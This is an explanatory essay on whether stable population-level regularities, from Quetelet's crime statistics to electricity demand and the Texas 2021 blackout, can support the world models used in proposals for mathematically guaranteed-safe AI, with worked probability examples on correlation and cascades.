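# Population-level behaviour as a basis for safety guarantees

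## What does it mean to base a safety guarantee on how a population behaves?

An aggregate regularity is a stable pattern in the total or average behaviour of many people, whatever each person does. An electricity company can plan for the evening peak without knowing who will cook at seven o'clock, and a life insurer can set premiums without knowing which customers will die this year. Engineers, regulators and bankers base safety decisions on such patterns. Some AI researchers now want powerful AI systems to carry mathematical guarantees of safety, and since those systems will act among people, any such guarantee requires some description of what people do. Describing a population may be easier than describing its members, but it is less clear that the description can be good enough to support a guarantee.

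### Stable totals, unpredictable people

In a classic observation, the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874) found from French court records that the criminal courts tried nearly the same number of people each year, for nearly the same mix of crimes. In the four years before 1830 they tried 28,686 people, or about 7,171 a year, and convicted 61 in every hundred. He called the prisons, galleys and scaffolds "an account paid with a terrifying regularity", in the translation given in *Adolphe Quetelet on crime* (2006), part of MacTutor's online history of mathematics. The yearly total had hardly changed by 1846, when it was 6,908, according to the French justice minister's report as summarised in *Translations* (1848).

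Quetelet (1984), in *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages*, an English version of his 1831 memoir, expected the figures to change if the state of France changed. The 1846 report gives this a little support. Food ran short late that year, and the number of people accused of property crimes rose by nearly 400 on the year before. Quetelet also saw that court records count people charged, and that they track crimes committed only while the police and courts work at a steady rate. He compared France with the Low Countries, where courts applied the French code without juries and convicted about 85 of every hundred accused. So a good part of the regularity depended on institutions, and a change in them could have ended it.

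Contemporaries took the crime figures as an attack on free will. Jahoda (2015), in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences*, distinguishes two claims that were conflated in the dispute. Quetelet held that only large-scale social phenomena follow laws. Henry Thomas Buckle, the English historian who made him famous, argued that laws also fix every individual act, which a safety guarantee does not need to assume.

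Individual lives have proved very hard to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers used data on 4,242 American families to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data included 12,942 variables for each family, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. Entrants saw the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest. The organisers scored each entry by R², which compares its squared errors with those from guessing the average for every family. A score of 0 means no improvement on that guess, and 1 means perfect prediction.

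The competition drew 160 teams, many of which used machine learning, but the best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression on four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than the best predictions were to the truth, and for outcomes such as eviction, the large errors were for families that had experienced the event. Salganik and colleagues caution that they studied only one dataset and six outcomes, and that other settings may be more predictable. Still, a lack of data or effort is an unlikely explanation for the result.

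The two findings are compatible. A forecaster who assigned every family the same average risk of eviction would score zero in the contest. The same forecaster could come close to the total number of evictions among 100,000 such families if the families' misfortunes were not linked, because individual errors would then largely cancel. Neither finding covers a society where an influential new system has just been introduced. Nobody was using Quetelet's totals to try to influence French society, whereas a safety guarantee has to hold while the system is acting on the people whose behaviour the guarantee depends on.

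### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a general scheme for such guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. In one of their examples, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, so its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, and the old test result would then no longer apply.

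Their alternative has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including people. The *safety specification* states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, sometimes with a permitted probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society decide this by collective deliberation. The *verifier* checks the AI system, or each of its outputs, against the specification within the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. This can work without anyone understanding the AI system's inner workings. The guarantee holds only if the world behaves as the model describes.

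World models vary a great deal in how much trust they deserve, and the proposal ranks them from 0 to 5:

- Level 0 has no explicit model, only assumptions buried in the training data.
- Level 1 is a simulator that a machine has learned and nobody can inspect.
- Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which researchers test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already written.
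- Level 3 consists of probabilistic cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 adds a formal proof that the model is a faithful simplification of physical law.
- Level 5 dispenses with a model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Quetelet's tables, or a utility's demand forecast, could reach Level 3 at best. No one can derive a city's cooking habits from physics.

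### A city's electricity as an example

Suppose an AI system schedules electricity for a city of 500,000 households. Every half-hour it decides which power stations run, when batteries charge and how much capacity stands in reserve. The world model covers the weather, the chance that a generator breaks down, the limits of the cables, and household demand. The specification might be that the chance of a forced disconnection on any given day must not exceed 1 in 10,000. The verifier takes each day's schedule and works out whether it meets that limit. Its answer can take three forms, and the differences between them matter for everything that follows. (The figures here are illustrative.)

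The strongest safety guarantee is a proof that covers every case. Suppose a city has 500,000 households, and each one's connection cuts out at 15 kilowatts. If the model lets any household draw up to that limit, the verifier must allow for all of them reaching it at once, which comes to 7.5 gigawatts. On a cold evening the average household might draw 2 kilowatts, or 1 gigawatt for the city. Almost nothing could invalidate such a proof, but to rely on it the city would have to pay for more than seven times the capacity it normally uses at the peak.

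A probability bound requires far less capacity. Suppose that, under the model, the chance that demand exceeds 1.3 gigawatts tomorrow and the chance that breakdowns leave less than 1.3 gigawatts available are each at most 1 in 20,000. A shortage requires at least one of these events, so its probability is at most their sum, 1 in 10,000, and the schedule passes. The reduction from 7.5 gigawatts to 1.3 comes entirely from a regularity in aggregate demand. It rests on years of demand records and the belief that half a million households will not all turn everything on together.

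The weakest form is an estimate. The verifier might simulate 100,000 days, find six shortages and report a risk of 6 in 100,000. With more simulated days, the figure converges on the true value within the model. But any finite run can miss a rare combination of events, so the estimate, unlike a sound bound, may fall below the true risk. On the proposal's 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, a method that only converges in the long run is at Level 6 or 7. Level 8 requires a formula for how much a finite run has left uncovered, and Level 9 requires a sound bound. Dalrymple and colleagues count only Levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

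### People inside the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that many world models will have to include human behaviour, but they call it "dubious" to assume that anyone can build a model of it that is both interpretable and highly accurate. A model that good would amount to an artificial general intelligence and would raise the problem it was meant to solve. They therefore expect that designers may sometimes have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

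One approach is to use a nondeterministic model, which lists the behaviours people might show without giving them probabilities, so a proof must cover them all. This keeps the model readable, since nobody has to explain why a person does one thing and not another. Designers can also mix levels of rigour within one system, using rigorous models for sensors and weaker ones for social phenomena.

In the electricity example, the nondeterministic approach lets each household do as it likes, so it yields the 7.5-gigawatt proof, a standard few cities would build to. Dalrymple and colleagues frame the list of behaviours person by person, but one could instead restrict the behaviour of the whole population, for example by ruling out any evening when total demand passes 1.3 gigawatts at a given temperature. The model would then need no assumptions about individuals, and a city could afford to build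 the capacity the proof requires, but the guarantee would depend entirely on the restriction being true. How much can be guaranteed without assumptions about how people's choices are linked is a mathematical question with some definite answers, which are covered later.

Errors in the model also accumulate. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that must hold for *n* steps and a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The chance that the model is right throughout is then at least (1−ε) multiplied by itself *n* times:

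(1−ε)ⁿ

A system proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, where ε bounds the model's error at each of n steps. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that probability is about 37%. If a city's scheduler takes one step every half-hour, 1,000 steps last about three weeks. Keeping the probability at 99% for a year, or 17,520 steps, would require ε to be below about 1 in 1.7 million.

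This is a lower bound, and the real odds may be better, since a model can be wrong without anyone coming to harm. But the multiplication is valid only if ε caps the chance of error at every step, whatever happened at the steps before. This condition is hard for a social model to meet. A demand forecast that fails once in a thousand half-hours over an ordinary year may fail far more often during a record cold spell, and ε has to cover the cold spell too. The proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from experience, and there is little experience of rare conditions.

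### Proofs, models and the world

All this supports a general objection to the programme, which is that a proof about symbols applies to the physical and social world only as far as the symbols describe that world correctly. For instance, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on part of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain design errors in the computer, but they could not prove that the rover would land safely. Sceptics expect that work on AI will likewise produce solid proofs about code but only rough approximations of everything the code affects.

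In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) accepts the need for world models. He argues that nobody can form a usable theory of how a large neural network behaves, so safety has to come from an outer system that can veto the network's outputs. An AI system's actions can do as much harm through their effects on people as through their physical effects, although most people who discuss world models have physics in mind. The outer system must therefore forecast the social world as well, and by Worden's own standard it must do so with a theory simple enough to prove things about.

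Given the doubts of Dalrymple and colleagues about modelling humans, this requirement looks impossible to meet, at least when modelling people one at a time. Worden's comparison with steam locomotives suggests what might meet it. A locomotive is a complicated machine, but it runs on rails and very rarely leaves them, so its safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches. An aggregate regularity would have to serve the same purpose as the rails, by being one simple fact reliable enough that the verifier can ignore nearly everything else about the people involved.

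Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers to the objection. They say a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that a more uncertain model yields a weaker guarantee. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate models of the world are possible. That seems to me the least persuasive answer for populations, since a scheduler can black out a city by misjudging demand, without a complicated plan or an accurate model.

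Their most general answer is that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that building a world model at least means writing those beliefs down where others can challenge them. This is right, and written assumptions are an advantage over a test result whose assumptions nobody has listed. But writing the assumptions down does not make them true, and a regulator who reads "total demand will stay below 1.3 gigawatts" still has to decide whether to believe it.

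Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a monitor that compares events with the world model after deployment. If the two diverge, a simpler and more trustworthy backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. This helps only if the backup can act faster than the crowd whose behaviour has changed. The paper also suggests limiting how long each approval lasts. For the city, a one-day approval covers 48 steps, and with ε = 0.001 the floor rises from 37% to about 95%. Renewing the approval every morning does not remove the accumulated risk unless the morning check catches the model's errors.

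### Where the work stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple launched. Part of the plan was to apply AI with quantitative guarantees to "cyber-physical" systems, in which software controls physical equipment. According to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA has dropped the planned second-phase call for such applications and turned to cybersecurity, while the first-phase projects run to their scheduled completion. ARIA revised the programme's thesis in May 2026 to reflect this change.

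ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because frontier AI had advanced faster than it projected, and it had given up the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Cybersecurity seemed the most urgent place to show what verification can do. ARIA's stated reason doesn't include the difficulty of modelling people, but proofs are also easier in cybersecurity, because a program's source code is already a formal object and much of the work doesn't require a theory of how a population behaves. Energy grid balancing remains on ARIA's list of possible demonstrations, along with supply chains and clinical trials.

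## Why are large groups predictable when their members are not?

A large group's total is predictable when its members' differences from the average cancel out, as when one household cooks early and another cooks late. Probability theory describes how quickly this effect strengthens as the group grows, and how little shared behaviour it takes to stop it.

### The law of large numbers and Hoeffding's inequality

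Under the law of large numbers, the average of many random quantities converges to their expected value as their number grows. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli proved it for yes-or-no events in a book published in 1713. The standard version assumes that the quantities are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others, and that they share one probability distribution with a finite mean.

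People in a city differ, but a version of the law of large numbers that Pafnuty Chebyshev proved in the 1860s allows each person a different distribution, as long as no one's behaviour is too variable. The law also assumes a finite mean, which holds for household electricity use because each connection cuts out at 15 kilowatts. That assumption can fail for some financial or disaster losses, where one case may outweigh all the others together. For most questions about populations, the main concern is whether people behave independently.

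The law of large numbers applies to averages, not totals. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50. In a million tosses, it typically differs from 500,000 by about 500. The absolute error is ten times larger, but it has fallen from 0.5% to 0.05% of the tosses. A safety margin can therefore be a smaller fraction of the total in a larger group, though it still has to grow in absolute terms.

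A verifier also needs a figure for a group of a given size, which the law does not provide. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a suitable bound in 1963. Suppose that N quantities are independent and that the i-th always lies between aᵢ and bᵢ. If S is their total and E[S] its expected value, then for any positive t:

P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²)

If N people each decide independently whether to act, the probability that the share who act exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most exp(−2Nε²). Calculating this bound requires only the limits of each person's distribution, not the distribution itself.

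If the 500,000 households in the electricity example were independent, the chance of demand rising from its expected 1 gigawatt to the planned limit of 1.3 would be at most e⁻¹⁶⁰⁰, a decimal with nearly 700 zeros before the first nonzero digit. To keep the chance of exceeding capacity below 1 in 20,000, the city would need only 1.024 gigawatts, a margin of 24 megawatts. No sensible grid operator would build to that figure. The inequality is correct, but it assumes independence, and the households are not independent because they all have the same weather.

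### The variance floor

Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its mean, and is calculated as the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. Suppose that each of N people's actions has variance σ² and that the correlation between any two people's actions is the same, ρ. This correlation measures how much their actions vary together. It is zero if they act independently and 1 if they always do the same thing.

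The variance of the total is the sum of N individual variances, each σ², and N(N−1) covariances, each ρσ², because every person forms a pair with each of the N−1 others. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(1−ρ)/N + ρσ²

As N grows, σ²(1−ρ)/N shrinks towards zero. The term ρσ² does not contain N, so it remains as a variance floor for the average however large the population becomes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* and have measured such a floor in the trading decisions of language models. They take ρ as the average correlation over all pairs, so the pairs need not be equally correlated.

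Another way to express the loss is as an effective number of people. This is the number of independent people whose average would be just as uncertain:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

For any fixed positive ρ, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out. Leslie Kish named the denominator the "design effect" in 1965, and survey statisticians have long used it to correct for interviewing people who live near one another and tend to give similar answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the formula to teams of language models that debate a question, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies it to repeated attempts by a single model.

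Dependence also weakens the evidence behind a guarantee. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on their combined precision "tend to be remarkably low". A regulator who consults ten demand forecasters may get the equivalent of far fewer than ten independent opinions if the forecasters all learned from the same records.

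### Ten thousand people

Suppose 10,000 people each take some action on a given day with probability 0.1, and the correlation between any two people's actions is ρ. The expected number who act is 1,000, whatever the value of ρ. Each person's variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the variance of the total is 900 × (1 + 9,999ρ).

| Pairwise correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the total | Effective number among 10,000 people | Effective number among 1,000,000 people |
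|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 99 | 909 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 301 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 671 | 20 | 20 |

A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of people is too small to notice by watching two of them, but across 10,000 people it makes the standard deviation of the total about ten times what it would be if they acted independently. The variance of the total is the sum of 10,000 individual variances and nearly 100 million covariances, so the covariances dominate even though each is tiny. The 10,000 people provide about as much information as 99 independent people, and adding another 990,000 would provide the equivalent of only one more.

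By the same arithmetic, a small correlation between households could make the city's schedule fail. Suppose that, after allowing for the forecast temperature, each household's demand has a standard deviation of 2 kilowatts. If households were independent, the city's total would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 megawatts. With ρ = 0.01 it would be about 100 megawatts, which puts 1.3 gigawatts only three standard deviations above the mean. If the total followed a normal curve, demand would pass that level about once in 740 such evenings, far more often than the 1 in 20,000 that the schedule allows. The schedule would pass only if ρ were below about 0.006.

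Two populations with the same ρ can have very different chances of producing a dangerous total. *The Phases of Hierarchy* considers agents who all copy a single choice with some small probability and otherwise decide independently. Suppose the 10,000 people, each of whom acts with probability 0.1, all copy a single choice on 1% of days. The total is then near 1,000 on about 99% of days, zero on about 0.9%, and 10,000 on about 0.1%. Now suppose instead that the probability of acting drifts from day to day around 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The total passes 1,200 on about one day in four but almost never gets near 10,000. Both populations have ρ = 0.01, and their totals have a standard deviation of 301. A service with capacity for 1,200 people would be overloaded on about one day in four in the drifting population. In the copying population it would be overloaded on only about one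 day in 1,000, but by all 10,000 people at once.

### What quiet periods hide

A small correlation ρ is hard to estimate from individuals. If two people are observed for n days, the estimate of their correlation has a sampling error of about 1/√n. For a true correlation of 0.01 to be twice the sampling error, the pair would have to be observed for 40,000 days, or more than a century.

Small trials have a similar weakness. In a trial with 20 people, a correlation of ρ = 0.01 raises the variance of the total by 19%. An estimate of that variance from a month of daily totals has an error of nearly 30%, so the trial would probably look like 20 people acting independently. At 10,000 people, the same correlation multiplies the variance by 101. A new system could therefore work well in the trial, yet the total could swing much more at full scale even though no one's behaviour had changed.

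Records for the whole population are much better at revealing dependence between people. If ρ is 0.01 every day, a few weeks of totals will show a standard deviation near 300 instead of the 30 expected under independence, a difference that is easy to notice. But records can only show dependence that occurred during the period they cover. Suppose that the 10,000 people act independently, with probability 0.1 on ordinary days and 0.5 on the one day in 1,000, on average, when alarming news breaks. On such a day, about 5,000 people act. The chance that a three-year record contains no such day is about one in three. An analyst with that record would correctly find a standard deviation of about 30 and no sign of correlation in those three years.

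Even over a very long record that included the alarming days, the average correlation ρ would be only about 0.002, so a low ρ is compatible with a total that occasionally reaches five times its usual level. If alarming news came every week, the measured ρ would rise sharply. This is one reason why correlations estimated in calm conditions can be too low for periods of stress. Another is that people who normally ignore one another may start to watch what others do.

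Correlation can also be zero while extremes occur together. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example, adapted here to two households. Rank each household's demand from 0 to 1. On half of all days, chosen at random, the two households have the same rank. On the other half, one has rank U and the other 1 − U, so one is high when the other is low. The correlation over all days is zero. Yet when one household is in its top tenth, the other is in its top tenth half the time, compared with a tenth of the time if they were independent. Statisticians call this tail dependence, and a verifier who checked only the ordinary correlation would miss it.

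### Common shocks

People's actions become correlated because one event affects them all, because they copy one another, or because an action becomes more worthwhile as more people take it. A common shock, such as a cold spell or a news report, can correlate the actions of people who have no contact with each other. During a cold spell, two strangers at opposite ends of a city turn up their heating on the same evening.

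A modeller can often deal with a known shock by including it in the model. Households' demand is strongly correlated over a winter, but much of that correlation disappears once the model accounts for temperature, time of day and public holidays. The remaining correlation comes partly from forecasting errors, since a forecast that is two degrees too warm is wrong for every household at once, and partly from events that nobody thought to include. Adding more known causes to the model gives no assurance about those events.

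### Imitation and thresholds

When people imitate each other, a disturbance can start with one person and spread. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person in an imaginary crowd a threshold, meaning the number of others who must join a riot before that person does. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 then joins in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

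If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so one person riots instead of 100. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, although the two crowds were almost identical.

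The general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share of people with thresholds of x or less, then:

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25. When their standard deviation is below about 12.2, the riot grows to no more than about six people, but just above that value nearly everyone joins.

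A forecaster who knew the threshold of everyone in a city still could not predict how far a riot would spread, because that depends on who happens to be in the crowd. Granovetter supposed that crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds from 0 to 99% are equally common. About 37% of such crowds contain no instigator, so no riot starts. Another 14% contain one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so the riot ends with one person. In the other half, the riot can spread further.

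Granovetter did not test his theoretical model against real crowds, and it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed that assumption. They simulated crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, with and without errors in which people joined too early or held back too long. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. An average error rate of 3% was enough to carry cascades across the gaps in thresholds where they would otherwise have stopped, so they converged on full participation and nearly all the variation between crowds disappeared within 25 steps.

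The effect was stronger in larger groups. With 1,000 people the variation vanished within ten steps, while groups of ten stayed hard to predict. So the extreme sensitivity in Granovetter's model may come partly from small crowds and rigid thresholds. But the predictable outcome in these simulations is that everybody riots, so a predictable group is not necessarily a safe one. Macy and Evtushenko also found that small errors made some groups less predictable. These groups had too few instigators to start a cascade under exact thresholds, but an occasional error was enough to set one off.

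### The Music Lab experiment

Historical records cannot show how much imitation affects predictability, because each history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several histories in parallel. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The researchers recruited most of these people through a site popular with American teenagers.

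The researchers assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. In the first experiment, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, with 7,192, the eight worlds listed the songs by popularity, which made other people's choices easier to notice.

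To measure unpredictability, the researchers calculated how much each song's share of all downloads differed between pairs of worlds. To estimate how much difference would arise by chance among groups of about 700 people, they split the independent group, which was twice as large as a world, into random halves 1,000 times. In both experiments the worlds differed more than the halves did, so social influence had made success less predictable. The difference was greater when the site ranked songs by popularity.

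Quality still had some effect on a song's success. The songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik recalled in KWIT's *Good Art Is Popular Because It's Good. Right?* (2014) that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one world and 40th in another. More data about the songs or listeners could not have removed this uncertainty, because the worlds had the same songs and, through random assignment, similar listeners.

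Social influence changed which songs people chose much more than how many they downloaded. According to the experiment's supplementary data, people in the eight worlds downloaded an average of 1.2 songs each in the first experiment, compared with 1.1 in the independent group. In the second, the averages were 1.4 and 1.5. A later analysis reported by MIT News found that the share of listeners who downloaded a song after sampling it was also consistent from world to world. The worlds diverged because people sampled different songs. A company could therefore have used downloads per person to plan its server capacity, but the figure would not have helped a record label predict which song would win.

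Whoever controls what information people see can influence the outcome. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up with 12,207 participants, in which the experimenters inverted the songs' displayed popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though this did not hold for the market as a whole. Salganik and colleagues expected influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, which have advertising and critics. But downloading music is a low-stakes choice, so it is less clear how far the result applies to choices about money or safety.

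### Strategic complementarity

Strategic complementarity means that each person gains more from an action the more others take it. Granovetter's rioters fit this description too, since the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows, and he argued that his model involved much more than imitation. He also gave the example of strikes, where a worker who walks out with three thousand colleagues is much less likely to be dismissed than one who walks out with three. Depositors in a bank run face a similar choice, because those who wait may find that the others have emptied the bank.

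Hiding other people's choices, as Music Lab did for its independent group, stops imitation but does not remove complementarity. Workers who cannot see what their colleagues are doing still have a reason to guess, and a rumour may change everyone's guess together. Nearly everyone working and nearly everyone striking may both be stable outcomes. In ordinary weeks people miss work for their own reasons, such as illness or a broken-down car, so absences look almost independent. Ten years of such records would give a good estimate of next week's sick leave, but they could not be used to estimate the size of a strike.

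### When dependence makes totals steadier

Dependence can also make a total more predictable. If ρ is negative, one person's action makes another's less likely, and the total varies less than it would under independence. Suppose a venue allocates exactly 1,000 tickets by lottery among 10,000 applicants. Each applicant still has a probability of 0.1, and nobody can predict who will get in, but the total is always 1,000. The pairwise correlation is only −1/9,999, or about −0.0001, yet it removes all the variation. Appointment systems, quotas and staggered working hours reduce variation in the same way. Some of the regularity that Quetelet found in French trials may have had a similar cause, since courts can hear only so many cases in a year.

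Negative correlation can reduce the variation in a group's total far less than positive correlation can increase it. In this example, the standard deviation would be 30 if people acted independently. Negative correlation can at most reduce it to zero, while positive correlation can raise it to 3,000 if all 10,000 people always do the same thing. The benefit of negative correlation also lasts only as long as the institution that produces it. If the venue abandons its ticket limit, past attendance will no longer predict how many people will come.

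Accurate shared information can steady a total even when it makes people act alike. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a single asset and moved its true value from 100 to 120 and then to 90. They started with traders who bought and sold at random, and replaced more and more of them with language models that received a signal of the true value. As the models' share of the market rose, the price followed the true value more closely. This held for all three models tested. The models tended to buy when the asset was cheap and sell when it was expensive, so their similarity helped to correct the price.

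The researchers then gave every model market commentary claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high. The pricing error now rose with the models' share of the market, reaching five to seven times the baseline when every trader was a model. The researchers ran each condition only three times, but the reversal was large. Adding more models could not average out the mistake, because they had all read the same commentary.

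## What does the one-day-in-ten-years standard for electricity supply guarantee?

Most North American electricity grids aim to have enough power stations that supply falls short of demand on no more than one day in ten years, on average. The target resembles the specification for the imaginary city, and planners also use a model of the weather, machines and customers to check whether a grid meets it. Unlike the city, real grids have a record of how well such a target works.

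### Why the total demand of households is smooth

Suppose each of the city's 500,000 households runs a 3-kilowatt kettle for ten minutes a day, at times unrelated to anyone else's. At any moment about 3,470 kettles are on, and the number typically varies by only about 60. Together they draw 10.4 megawatts (MW), give or take about 0.2. Engineers call this diversity of use. A single house may briefly draw 10 kilowatts or more, but because houses peak at different moments, a network designer can plan for just a fraction of that per house in a large group.

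In practice, kettle use is correlated across households because people wake at similar hours and watch the same television. When England's World Cup semi-final against West Germany ended in 1990, demand in Britain jumped by about 2,800 MW. Grid operators had prepared for the jump because the match was in the television schedule.

A simple model for forecasting demand has this form:

demand = usual level for that hour and type of day + effect of temperature + adjustment for recent demand + error

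Analysts fit the first three terms to several years of records. The effect of temperature is usually U-shaped because people use electricity for heating in cold weather and cooling in hot weather. The adjustment for recent demand accounts for slower changes, such as a factory closure. Many operators now use machine learning instead of simple formulas, but the inputs are much the same.

Day-ahead forecasts of demand on a large grid are typically wrong by about 1 to 3%. If the errors of 20 million households were independent, the total would be off by only a few hundredths of a percent. Nearly all the error is therefore shared across households, an example of the variance floor. On a grid with 100,000 MW of demand, a 2% error is 2,000 MW, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

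The lockdowns of spring 2020 showed how much these forecasts depend on routine. Demand fell by 15% or more in countries such as Italy, Spain and France, and weekday demand began to resemble Sunday demand. Models that relied on the calendar made unusually large errors until they had enough new data. The grids coped easily because demand was lower than forecast.

### Loss-of-load expectation

Planners measure the risk of having too little capacity by the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE), which is the expected number of days a year on which demand exceeds the available supply. In its simplest form:

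LOLE = Σ P(available capacity on day d < peak demand on day d)

To calculate the sum, planners use the probability that each power station is out of service to work out how likely each level of total available capacity is. They then compare those levels with the peak demand on every day of the year. Modern studies usually simulate thousands of years hour by hour, combining random breakdowns with the weather of many past years.

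One day in ten years means a loss of load expectation (LOLE) of 0.1 days per year. Engineers developed the probability method in the 1930s and 1940s, and the American engineer Giuseppe Calabrese gave an influential account of it in 1947. The one-day-in-ten-years target dates from about the same period. Engineers seem to have chosen it by judgement, since nobody is known to have derived it from the cost of blackouts.

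Most targets in North America still take this form, according to NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026). NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces reliability rules for the continent's main power grids. Its assessment also uses two other measures, because LOLE doesn't show how long a shortage lasts or how many people it affects. The first is the expected hours of shortage per year. NERC treats more than 2.4 hours, equivalent to one full 24-hour day in ten years, as high risk. The second is the share of demand that goes unmet, with a limit of 20 parts per million.

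The target also covers only whether there is enough generation, while faults in local, lower-voltage networks cause 80% of all interruptions to customers. A household could lose power every winter because of falling trees even if its grid comfortably meets the standard.

### A worked example

Suppose a grid has ten power stations of 100 MW each and a peak demand of 600 MW every day. Each station is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. There is a shortage if five or more are out at once, which has a probability of about 0.000064 on any day. The expected number of days with a shortage is therefore about 0.023 a year, well within the standard of 0.1.

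Now suppose that one day a year is freezing, and each station has a 40% chance of failing on that day. The chance of a shortage on that day alone is 37%. If people also turn up their heating and demand increases to 700 MW, four failures are enough to cause a shortage, and the chance rises to 62%.

| Assumptions | Expected shortage days per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stations fail independently, 5% of the time | 0.023 | 43 years |
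| One freezing day a year, when each station fails with probability 40% | 0.39 | 2.6 years |
| The same, with demand of 700 MW on the freezing day | 0.64 | 1.6 years |

The freezing day raises the average failure rate only from 5% to 5.1%. A planner who used the correct average but assumed that stations fail independently would calculate an LOLE of 0.025, when the true figure is at least 0.39. Over the whole year, the correlation between failures at any two stations is only about 0.007.

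The planner could bring the last case within the standard by building five more stations, for a total of fifteen, but the extra five would be needed on hardly any other day. Alternatively, the owners could protect the existing ten against cold. If that cut each station's failure rate on the freezing day to 10%, the LOLE would fall to about 0.036 without any new capacity. Reducing the shared cause of failure can be much more effective than adding to the margin, but the planner has to know the cause first.

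Most of the confidence in an LOLE figure has to come from the model, because shortages are too rare for a record without any to confirm the figure. If shortages occurred independently at twice the permitted rate, the chance of having none in five years would still be 37%.

### Texas in February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that serves most of the state and has few connections to neighbouring grids. Before the winter of 2020–21, ERCOT considered an extreme case in which demand reached 67,208 MW while nearly 14,000 MW of capacity was out of service. It calculated that the grid would still have about 1,350 MW to spare.

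On the evening of 14 February, during a severe cold spell, demand passed 69,000 MW, a winter record. Power stations then began to fail faster than operators could replace their output. For more than two days, an average of about 34,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable. ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect customers, cutting demand by as much as 20,000 MW at the worst point, and the cuts lasted almost three days. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

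In its extreme case, ERCOT underestimated demand by a few per cent, but outages by more than half. Cold froze equipment at power stations of every kind. It also froze gas wells and pipelines, so gas-fired stations that still worked ran short of fuel. Some of the disconnections then cut electricity to gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical, which reduced the fuel supply further. Many Texan homes have electric heating, so the weather that disabled the stations also raised demand, as in the last row of the table.

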